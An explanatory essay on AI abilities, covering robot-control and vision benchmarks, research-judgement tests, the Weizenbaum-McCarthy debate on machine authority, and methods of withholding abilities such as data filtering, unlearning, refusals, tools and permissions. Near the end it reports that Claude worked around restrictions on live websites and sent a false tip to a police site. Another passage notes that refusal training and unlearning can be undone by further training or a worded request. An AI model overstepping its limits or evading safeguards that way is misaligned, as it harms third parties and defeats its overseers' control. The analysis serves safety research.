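Two tests from autumn 2026 measured transfer directly. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, in which ordinary language models write and run code to control a simulated Unitree robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each task, the model gets five practice episodes, from which it may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then has to do the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

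Three of the ten tasks require the robot to work something out and then act on it: playing a melody on a toy piano, delivering checkmate in one move on a simulated chessboard, and adding a number on an abacus. In the other seven, the robot has to carry a box to a shelf, put a dish in a dishwasher, load laundry into a washing machine, fit a part onto a moving cart, pour water through a coffee dripper, water plants, and walk to a goal.

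OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100. It completed the task in 61 of its 100 episodes, and partial progress also earns some points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5 points and 43 completed episodes. Astra was perfect at the piano, the abacus and the cart, and every model reached the goal in every walking episode. But in 90 dishwasher episodes, the models together got five dishes into the rack. No model ended an episode with any laundry in the machine.

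This poor result for language models is weaker evidence about robots in general, because direct control is not the best way to operate one. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models handle objects far better when they work through a vision-language-action model, a program trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The combination still did worse overall than that program alone, though the strongest language models helped with tasks the program could not do by itself.

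In September 2026, Figure's chief executive announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test a system built for robots (Adcock, 2026). Its humanoids worked there without any new training, having learned elsewhere to fold towels, tidy up toys and make beds. Figure collected no data in the homes and kept the toys, towels and bedding used in the trials out of the training for those chores. An attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

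Figure also ran the trials with a version of the system that had the same design and the same training in the three chores, but had not first learned from Index. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the trials, gives the results for each chore.

| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
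| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | Pillows and duvet corners in place, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's own text gives the lower total as 9%, which is the number most news reports repeat.)

Since only the Index data differed, the data must have caused the improvement. This matters for Erdil's argument that better algorithms are what is missing, because success rose more than sixfold with the same algorithm. However, the comparison makes Figure's gain look larger because the weaker version was trained from scratch. Many competing systems build on models that have already learned from images and text, as Figure's previous model did, and would probably have done better than 8%.

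A fairer measure of progress is the comparison with that previous model, which had to train on data from the place where it would work. The new model matched the earlier one's success rate in 30 homes it had never seen, using half as much task-specific data, according to ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). But others in the industry think the system does not generalise at all, according to the headline of GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). The trials covered only three chores, and Figure tuned a separate version of the model for each, so no single version could do all three.

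Toys probably had the lowest success rate because the robot had to get more of them right, which gave errors more chances to compound, even though a toy is easier to handle than a towel. If each toy is an independent attempt, a 40% chance of putting away about 14 toys implies a success rate of roughly 94% per toy. The same calculation for four towels gives only 89% per towel.

For now, companies use people to help with what robots can't yet do alone. The robotics company 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO, and Salvador notes that owners will be able to book a remote expert to supervise it through unfamiliar or complicated tasks.

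### Seeing, and working out what is not shown

Handling objects depends on seeing them correctly, and the best AI models still make mistakes with pictures that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, some in text and some with images. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

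The questions come in families of four, each built around one original question. Most benchmarks count whether a model answers correctly on a single try, and the top five models scored 96% to 98% that way. Kelly and colleagues also asked every question repeatedly and calculated a stricter score, which required a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and across the related questions in a family. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score. Some drop is inevitable, since four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, would all be right only 89% of the time. But people who rely on a model need it to be right every time, so the stricter score is closer to what they experience.

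The top five systems scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they had the abilities the exam requires but failed to use them consistently. Machines can now count mugs, but making them do it reliably is still hard.

These scores understate how well models answer easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. But the questions they kept included text as well as images, and 73% of the wrong answers were still failures of visual perception.

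Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested whether models can work out what a picture implies but does not show. They used 522 questions about photographs and silent video clips, excluding any that a sharp enlargement of the right spot would answer. In one, the model has to judge whether a car would fit between two parked cars. In another, it has to explain why someone running after a bus stops. Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6% on a single try. It got 6.6% with the pictures removed, so it was not relying on the wording alone.

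The human score is high partly because of how the questions were chosen. Reviewers kept only the 15% of drafts on which they all agreed, so other people were likely to agree with them too. This does not explain the models' low scores, because the reviewers selected for human agreement, not machine failure. The selection matters more for questions about people's motives and relationships, where models did worst, averaging 24% compared with 34% on the rest. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a "right" answer about what somebody in a video intends is one that agrees with their annotators, who may have similar backgrounds.

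The two results call for different remedies. Repeated checks might help a model that can count mugs but sometimes miscounts, but they will not help much if the model cannot judge the gap between two cars.

### Why more reasoning helps less with pictures

Most leading models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can pay for a longer one. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, longer reasoning helped far less on visual questions than on questions using text and symbols. This is probably because a sum or logic puzzle gives the model everything it needs in the question, and each step can build on the one before, whereas the model often misreads a picture before it starts reasoning.

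Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53% of them, the model had misread something visible, such as an object's size or the direction a person was facing. A model that misjudges the width of a parking space, for example, can reason correctly from that width and still give the wrong answer. In another 41%, the model had failed to infer something outside the picture, such as an earlier event or a hidden quantity. Only 5% involved faulty reasoning from correct facts.

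More effort raised scores overall, but unevenly. On questions about what must have happened before a scene, GPT-6 Astra got 64% right at its "high" setting and 50% at the next setting up. On questions about whether someone could reach something, its score stayed between 22% and 26% at all four settings.

Letting models look again helped more than letting them reason for longer. When Guo and colleagues let models use software tools to inspect the images, Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3% on a subset of 388 questions, and the best combination of model and tools reached 59.3%. Raising the number of video frames from 10 to 500 added 17.9 points to Astra's score on the videos. The tools barely reduced one kind of error, in which a model sees two objects overlap in a flat image and concludes that they line up in space. Models made 102 such errors without tools and 101 with them, because enlarging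 a photograph does not add information about depth. A robot may make fewer of these errors, since it can move and look from another angle.

### Applying the test of difficulty

The four questions for judging whether an ability is hard to build have much the same answers for hands and eyes. Many people want a robot that does housework. Laundry folding and cleaning are the features consumers ask for most, and robots that only vacuum floors or mow lawns already make up a $10 billion market. Companies are also making large-scale efforts to build such robots. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that Figure plans to pay people a billion dollars within a year to film their chores, and Tencent Technology reports that Figure has committed another $3.5 billion to computing power.

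The problem is also not limited to one developer or method. Rivière and Denain describe companies that start from models of images and language, video generators, huge simulations, or recordings of real robots. Their methods differ much more than those of language-model companies, but none of them has achieved reliable transfer on the hardest tasks. The evidence from vision is somewhat weaker. When five or more models failed one of Guo and colleagues' questions, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason, but models trained in similar ways may share the same weakness.

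These gaps seem to be technical rather than deliberate, since robots drop towels while trying to fold them and models miscount mugs rather than refuse to count them. Both gaps are shrinking. Robots passed the challenge tasks described in Scientific American within months. On Guo and colleagues' questions, Anthropic's Opus models scored 23.5% (version 4.8), 30.5% (version 5) and 44.6% (version 5.5). They did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well beat its predecessor's 53.6%.

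Rivière and Denain suggest that a general-purpose robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large market even at about $20,000. Figure's robots put away all the toys in 40% of attempts, which implies that they fail with about one toy in 16. To succeed in 90% of attempts, they would have to fail with only about one toy in 130, or detect the toys they missed and go back for them.

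## Judgement as a skill and as an authority

It is much harder to check whether a machine has judged something well than whether a robot has put a towel in a basket. The word "judgement" also has two meanings. As a skill, it means choosing well where no rule or quick check settles the matter, as when an editor picks the better of two manuscripts. As an authority, it means being the one whose decision counts. An experienced court clerk may know better than a new judge what sentence fits a crime, but only the judge can impose it.

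A machine may lack the skill of judgement because nobody knows how to build it, and the authority to use judgement because people withhold it. The two are easy to confuse because a lack of skill is often the reason for withholding authority, as it partly is at ExxonMobil. A limit on authority can also depend on the machine's own skill. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills routine gaps in its instructions by itself but waits for the user on consequential decisions. The model has to judge which decisions are consequential, so the limit is only as reliable as that judgement.

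### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested the skill of judgement on choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task that has no answer key. Such research often concerns the risks of systems that do not exist yet, so the only available standard is what experienced researchers think.

Baig and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, discussing their disagreements and revising their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often a proposal could appear,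 because one proposal would otherwise have been in 40 of 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs.

Other researchers scored the same proposal higher an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, and the worst on about 41%. Guessing would get 50%. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance, and there is no clear evidence that the others beat it. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

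Some of the failures occurred because the models focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the instructions had told both people and models not to do. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Given its overall score of 60%, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Random guessing would have done better, which suggests that the model consistently applied the wrong criterion. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

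The test may also have understated the models' skill. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that both sides in *TASTE* had too little to work with. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The models also had nobody to argue with.

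It is too early to call this kind of judgement hard to build. Models from eight companies did badly on *TASTE*, but it was the first benchmark of its kind, and it is unclear whether any of the companies had seriously tried to train the skill.

### What disagreement among experts does to a score

Working alone, the researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs. Agreement reached 68% after discussion, counting only judgements made with strong confidence, and rose further when Baig and colleagues required the two-point gap. The 77% therefore measures how often experts agree on clear cases, and they would agree less often on a typical set of proposals.

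A simple model shows how disagreement affects the scores. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77,

which gives q ≈ 0.87. A perfect judge would therefore match the experts' labels only 87% of the time, because the other 13% of the labels are wrong. A judge who is right with probability m matches them with probability

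mq + (1 − m)(1 − q).

Setting this equal to Fable 5's 60% gives m ≈ 0.64. On these assumptions, the real gap between the experts and the model is 23 points (87% against 64%), compared with 17 points in the raw scores.

Random errors in the labels pull every score towards 50%, so they can hide skill but can't push a competent judge below chance. A score below 50% must come from bad luck on a small set of pairs or from preferring the kind of proposal that the experts disliked.

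The calculation fails if experts make the same mistakes. They would then agree without being right, and a model that knew better would be marked down for disagreeing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) provides some evidence against the idea that models disagree with experts because they know better. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models found the broad directions that each field took but rarely the concrete approaches. If they had spotted good ideas that people had missed, the proposals that matched no human paper should have impressed expert reviewers, but those proposals did worst in a blind review. The reviewers were human too, so this result reduces the worry about shared mistakes but does not remove it.

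### When results come back

Forecasting is a better test of judgement because the world eventually provides the answer. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

B = average of (f − o)².

A lower Brier score means a more accurate forecast. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who gives a 70% chance to something that happens scores 0.09 on that question. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ongoing ForecastBench contest, reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

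In *TasteVal* (2026), the best AI system beat the human expert baseline at choosing experiments, a kind of research judgement that can be checked against results. Wei's rule about easy verification would predict this contrast with *TASTE*. But the two tests used different tasks and different experts, so feedback may not fully explain the contrast.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar divide within political science. The newest models designed better studies than those in published work by a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This seems to contradict *IdeaTaste*, in which models were good at broad directions and weak on concrete plans. The difference may arise partly because *IdeaTaste* measures how closely a plan resembles what people went on to do, so a sound but unusual design counts as a miss. That would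 not explain why the expert reviewers also expected the models' proposals to succeed less often.

### Weizenbaum's argument about authority

A machine that outscored every expert on such tests would still have no authority unless people gave it some. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people sometimes should not give machines authority. Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation, and he had been disturbed by how much people read into it.

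Weizenbaum argued that the limits on the use of computers are ethical, rather than resting his case on what computers are unable to do. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes a passage in which he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right. But he thought they would always do so on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". He also distinguished deciding, which a programmer can reduce to calculation, from choosing. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of his book, describes choosing as the product of judgement that takes in emotions and other things that mathematics leaves out.

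The argument has two strands, and technical progress would affect them differently. The first is that nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, so nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. This objection is about skill, and it would lapse if someone built a wise machine. The second is that a computer's understanding of people will always be alien, because it learns from a different kind of life. Weizenbaum wrote in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) that he saw no way to set a limit on a computer's intelligence, but that it would remain alien to some human affairs however far it developed.

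His main example was psychotherapy. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects, just as he thought some surgeons come to see everyone that way after years of cutting and sewing. Relieving the patients' symptoms would not have satisfied him. He pointed out that lobotomy also "cured" certain disorders, and he asked what the patients lost in exchange.

### McCarthy's reply

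John McCarthy, a founder of AI research at Stanford, attacked the book in a review called *An Unreasonable Book*. He accepted that computers should not do some tasks, but only because nobody should do them. He saw nothing wrong with letting a program practice psychotherapy if psychotherapy is worth doing and the program cures people.

The two men then argued by electronic mail. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy disputed that different experience prevents understanding. He noted that deaf-blind people develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. Turing had used Helen Keller for much the same purpose. The example is weaker than McCarthy thought, because it shows only that a mind can do without sight and hearing. Deaf-blind people still have human bodies, families and feelings, so their case doesn't show that a mind can do without the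 rest of human experience.

McCarthy made a stronger point about evidence when he asked whether it would be immoral to try to make a program that gave psychiatric treatment, if its makers tested it for benefits and side effects as medicine requires. A treatment that destroyed part of the patient's personality would fail as a cure, so lobotomy was not an argument against cures. He did not support any existing program, and he thought work on a computer psychotherapist would be premature until people understood the mind better.

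This makes part of the dispute testable. If machine therapy makes patients see themselves as objects, researchers could measure that change as a side-effect in a trial. But Weizenbaum also feared harm to the whole culture's idea of a human being. A trial comparing treated and untreated patients would miss that harm, because both groups live in the same culture.

McCarthy also wanted to know who would decide which research was off limits. Weizenbaum had called some projects obscene, and McCarthy asked how a poor graduate student could be sure of avoiding that label. In his response to the review, Weizenbaum had already written that people do not need expert guidance on moral questions. That may be true of a person's own conduct, but a hospital or court needs a rule that people with different consciences can follow.

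*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) took a position between the two. Buchanan, another Stanford computer scientist, thought Weizenbaum's view could lead people to prefer the worst human decision-maker to the best program. He also doubted that treating someone as less than a whole person is always wrong, since elections deliberately treat voters as anonymous. He proposed leaving the decision with a competent manager who understands the basis for a program's advice and is willing to override it. This keeps the authority human and uses whatever skill the machine has. However, it becomes harder as the machine improves, because a manager who can no longer follow the program's reasoning has no good basis for overriding it.

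### Prediction and what outcomes are worth

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb separate prediction from judgement. Prediction means using the information one has to fill in the information one lacks, and judgement means working out how much each possible outcome is worth. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella can get the chance of rain from a weather forecast, but still has to judge how much they mind getting wet. The economists describe AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap, and they argue that judgement becomes more valuable as a result, because people have more predictions to act on.

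Their "judgement" is narrower than the skill that *TASTE* measures, which mixes prediction with valuation. Baig and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement between their researchers. In 23% of cases, the researchers predicted different outcomes, for example about how well a technique would work in new settings. Later experiments could settle many of these disagreements. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which no experiment would settle. In a further 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal.

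Agrawal and colleagues recognised that a machine can also learn to predict people's valuations from their past choices. A program trained on thousands of a doctor's decisions might correctly predict the next one. It would have some of the doctor's skill at weighing outcomes, but the standard would still be the doctor's, and whose valuations should count is a question of authority.

### A sentencing decision

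Suppose a judge has to choose between prison and probation for a man convicted of burglary. To keep the example simple, suppose the only purpose of prison is to prevent another crime. Let p be the probability that he commits one if released, h the harm it would do, and c the harm that prison does to him, his family and the public purse. Prison is the better choice if

p × h > c, or equivalently p > c/h.

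A judge who considers a new burglary four times as bad as the prison term will imprison anyone whose risk of committing one is above 25%, while a judge who considers it twice as bad will imprison anyone above 50%. If a program puts a man's risk at 30%, the first judge will send him to prison and the second will let him go, even though both accept the program's estimate.

A better program might show that his risk was really 5% or 80%, and then the judges would agree. So better prediction can make differences in values matter less often, but it can't determine which ratio is right. Real judges also punish people for what they have already done, and no forecast helps them decide how much punishment a past burglary deserves.

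Each part of the gap between the program and the judge needs different evidence. Researchers can test prediction by comparing forecasts with later convictions, but nobody learns what a prisoner would have done on probation. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City, by using the fact that some judges release far more people than others. They estimated that a program could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Poor prediction therefore can't be the only reason that judges still make these decisions.

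No outcome shows whether someone has weighed harms well or correctly decided what an offender deserves. To test a program on these tasks, researchers would need a study like *TASTE*. They would give the same case files to the program and a panel of judges, give the judges time to discuss them, and measure how often the judges agree with one another. If the program agreed with the judges as often as they agreed among themselves, there would be little evidence that it lacked the skill. If it agreed much less often, it might lack the skill or apply different values, and the reasons it gave would help researchers tell which.

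Neither test would give the program the power to sentence anyone. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's risk score but not to let the score determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The ruling partly reflected doubts about the score, including its accuracy for individuals, so it does not show how the court would rule on a program with a much better record.

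A survey could help to separate doubts about a machine's skill from objections to its authority. Researchers could tell some respondents that a sentencing program does slightly worse than experienced judges and tell others that it does much better, then ask both groups whether it should decide alone. If support rose steeply with the program's stated skill, most of the opposition would be about skill and would shrink as machines improved. If support hardly changed, respondents might object to the program's authority, as Weizenbaum did, or they might not believe what the researchers had told them. Asking them how good they thought the program was would help to rule out disbelief.

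## How developers leave abilities out, and how well it holds

Most ways of withholding an ability from an AI system block its use but leave the ability in place. For example, a court that stops a program from deciding criminal sentences doesn't change the program, which can still calculate a risk score. Only a few methods stop the system from acquiring the ability at all. Developers can intervene at six points, from the choice of training data to the decision to release the system.

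| Point | What the developer removes | What stays in the system | What restores the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Material that teaches the ability | General skills, including the skill of using the missing facts | Further training on the material, or access to it |
| Training objective | The incentive to learn the ability | Whatever the system picks up indirectly | Further training with an ordinary objective |
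| Later training | The tendency to show the ability | Much of the underlying knowledge | A cunning request, or a little further training |
| Affordances | A tool, a connection or a body | The skill of using it | Giving the tool back |
| Permission | The freedom to act without approval | The skill and the tools | A change of settings or rules |
| Release | Outsiders' access to the system | Everything | Publication or theft |

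A developer who changes the training data has to train a new model, whereas an operator can change a permission in seconds. Changes made early in development therefore take more work, but they also tend to be harder to undo.

### Three measures

A good omission removes the target ability, spares the others and is expensive to reverse.

Raw test scores understate how much an omission removes, because a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% on a quiz with four options. A better measure is the share of the score above chance that disappears:

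share removed = (score before − score after) ÷ (score before − 25%).

By this measure, a fall from 65% to 45% removes half the ability.

Damage to other abilities matters because ruining the whole system would also remove the target ability. A model that answers every question with gibberish would reveal no dangerous knowledge, but it would also be useless.

Testers often neglect to measure how hard it is to restore a removed ability. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, criticise existing tests for looking only at a model's predictions, and propose measuring how long the model takes to relearn what it lost. Ideally, a model after unlearning would be indistinguishable from one that had never seen the material, but according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), guaranteeing this is infeasible for large language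 models. A model that scores low on tests of the removed material may therefore be suppressing knowledge it still has.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some of them without texts on areas of biology that could be misused. They then tested the models on harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

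The strictest filter, a list of keywords, discarded 8% to 9% of the documents. The average score on the target questions fell from 39.7% to 29.9%, losing about two-thirds of its margin above chance. The models did no better than guessing when they had to judge each answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could compare the options, perhaps because the options contain clues.

The average score on general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%. With a gentler filter, which used a second program to check suspicious documents in the last phase of training, the average rose to 57.9%. Most of that rise came from one reading test, so it is safer to conclude that the filter did no measurable harm than that it improved the model.

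The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. That is more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand, but only about 1/1,800 of the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think a shortage of good material may be a bigger obstacle, because the harmless test questions and texts they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

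Filtering removes facts from a model but not its ability to use them if they are supplied. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well, so a search tool could restore much of what the filter had removed. Circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts a model's processing of chosen topics, made the models worse at using such passages. No defence they tested withstood the combination of further training and supplied passages.

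O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false texts on the subject, hoping to implant wrong beliefs, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false texts made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

Deleting whole documents is crude because models can learn from scraps of text. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to dividing the computation by only about 30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one answer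 described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not of more distant subjects. It also made the model easier to control. After being trained to refuse medical questions, the model whose training data had medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary questions. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

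Removing training data could harm a model's other abilities more in larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough computation, models trained on all the data beat models trained on data selected by the filters it tested. Those filters removed low-quality text rather than text on a dangerous subject, so the result is a reason for caution but only indirect evidence of this harm.

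### Changing the training objective

Filtering gives a model no signal about how to behave on the missing subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds such a signal using some of the medical documents its filter had removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting those documents.

Bringing the largest model, with about a billion parameters, back to an unfiltered model's level on medical text took 2.09 million tokens of further training, compared with only 0.10 million after document filtering alone. The model became only slightly worse at predicting general text. Its performance on biology fell more, but its error on biology questions rose only about a seventh as much as its error on medical questions.

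The figure of 0.10 million tokens seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted 300 million, but the two studies measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model could predict medical prose as well as an unfiltered one, which probably depends partly on style and vocabulary, while O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. Medicine is also a broader subject, so more of it may get past a filter.

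The twentyfold advantage over document filtering may not hold generally either. On medical questions, a model with token filtering caught up with the suppressed model by the end of the further training. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the model's original training data.

Still, some evidence suggests that a suppressed ability can be harder to restore than to learn for the first time. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes small networks that first learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text that lacked some of its rules. The longer this second phase lasted, the longer the networks took to relearn the missing rules. Relearning the lowest-level rules took longer than learning them from scratch, because the networks first had to undo the suppression.

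Filtering may work less well for tendencies than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that precise facts come from a few documents, which a filter can find, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. To leave out a tendency such as pursuing goals, a developer might do better to change the training objective, as in Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI.

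### Refusals and unlearning

Most developers also intervene after the main training, for example by teaching a model to refuse certain requests. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge intact. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred steps of further training consistently undo such safeguards, and sometimes a carefully worded request is enough.

Unlearning is more ambitious because it tries to remove the knowledge itself from a finished model. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) compares several methods on three small models. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted material. The paper's own method looks for the parts of the network that matter most for the unwanted subject, then changes only those parts while trying not to affect other abilities.

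The results below are for one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on questions about the same area of biology that O'Brien and colleagues studied.

| Measure | Gradient ascent | Targeted method |
|---|---|---|
| Score before unlearning | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Score after unlearning | 38.9% | 37.8% |
| Share removed, allowing for guessing | 65% | 68% |
| General ability kept | 87.4% | 95.8% |
| Score after 25 steps of further training | 61.0% | 44.5% |
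| Score after 100 steps of further training | 64.5% | 58.4% |

Both methods removed about two-thirds of the score above chance, about as much as filtering did in *Deep Ignorance*, so all three would have looked equally good on a test of the target ability alone. But after gradient ascent, the model regained 85% of its lost score within 25 steps and nearly all of it within 100. After the targeted method, it still regained about three-quarters within 100 steps.

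Das and Roy also looked for the missing knowledge by training a simple program to read answers from the model's internal activity. Before unlearning, the program was right about 76% of the time. Gradient ascent only reduced this to about 68%, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still there. The targeted method reduced it to 31.5%, close to chance, yet the model soon relearned most of what it had lost. Failing to find knowledge inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge has been permanently removed.

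O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version of this biology test, so they removed questions that models could guess. A model that scores below 46% on the standard version may have lost some of its ability to guess from cues such as answer length, as well as its knowledge of biology.

The figures of 100 and 10,000 steps come from studies that used different models, questions and training procedures, so we can't conclude that filtering lasts a hundred times as long as unlearning. Rathi and Radford directly compared two kinds of filtering with a leading unlearning method. Undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

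Removed knowledge can return even when nobody is trying to restore it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on harmless sentences could bring back forgotten information if the sentences had the same form as the forgotten ones, even when they were about different people or things. But in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), models that had unlearned part of a subject improved with teaching but did not return to their original level. The gap was widest when the researchers had removed 30% to 50% of the material.

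### Taking away tools

Developers can limit what a system does by denying it tools, without changing what it knows. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) sort agents into five levels by what they can reach. At the lowest level, an agent can only work with text that someone gives it. The next three levels add safe local tools, then read-only access to outside sources, then changes that are easy to reverse, such as saving a draft. At the highest level, an agent can take steps that are hard to undo, such as making a payment.

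In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic suspended the access even though it called the impact minimal.

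A restriction that a model can get around works only if the model tends to respect it. Cutting the internet connection is more reliable, and Anthropic can reverse it without any research. But tests without live internet reveal less about how Claude behaves on real websites, so the company may miss useful abilities and bad habits that would appear only there.

### Setting permissions

An agent's permissions can change while its model and tools stay the same, as in the imagined research agent Feng and colleagues use as an example. Feng and colleagues define each of their five levels by the user's role.

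| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research; the user gives feedback but may be unable to take over |
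| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but asks before taking consequential steps |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone; the user watches and can intervene in an emergency |

Level one could suit a user who wants to learn how to plan research or who will be responsible for any mistakes. Raising the level can also reduce the user's control. At level two, the user can edit the agent's work directly, but at level three they may only be able to pause the agent and ask for changes.

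In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define autonomy differently, as the capacity to act without outside direction. They adapt their scale from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. An agent with low autonomy in their sense may lack the necessary skill, while one with low autonomy in Feng and colleagues' sense may have the skill and lack only permission.

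In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues published separate scales for capability and permission, which avoid this ambiguity. An agent's capability rating sets a ceiling on what it may do, and reviewers choose a permitted level at which the risk is acceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the company has to redesign the system. The risk depends largely on whether mistakes can be undone. A programmer can undo an agent's changes to a code repository, but nobody can reliably undo a wrong command to a chemical plant.

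Safin and Balta argue that an agent's permission and tools should be set together. The less a person supervises an agent, the fewer of its mistakes they can correct, so an unsupervised agent should have fewer ways to do damage. An agent that reads new legislation and posts summaries on an internal page can safely run alone because it changes no official record, but an agent that files contracts needs more supervision.

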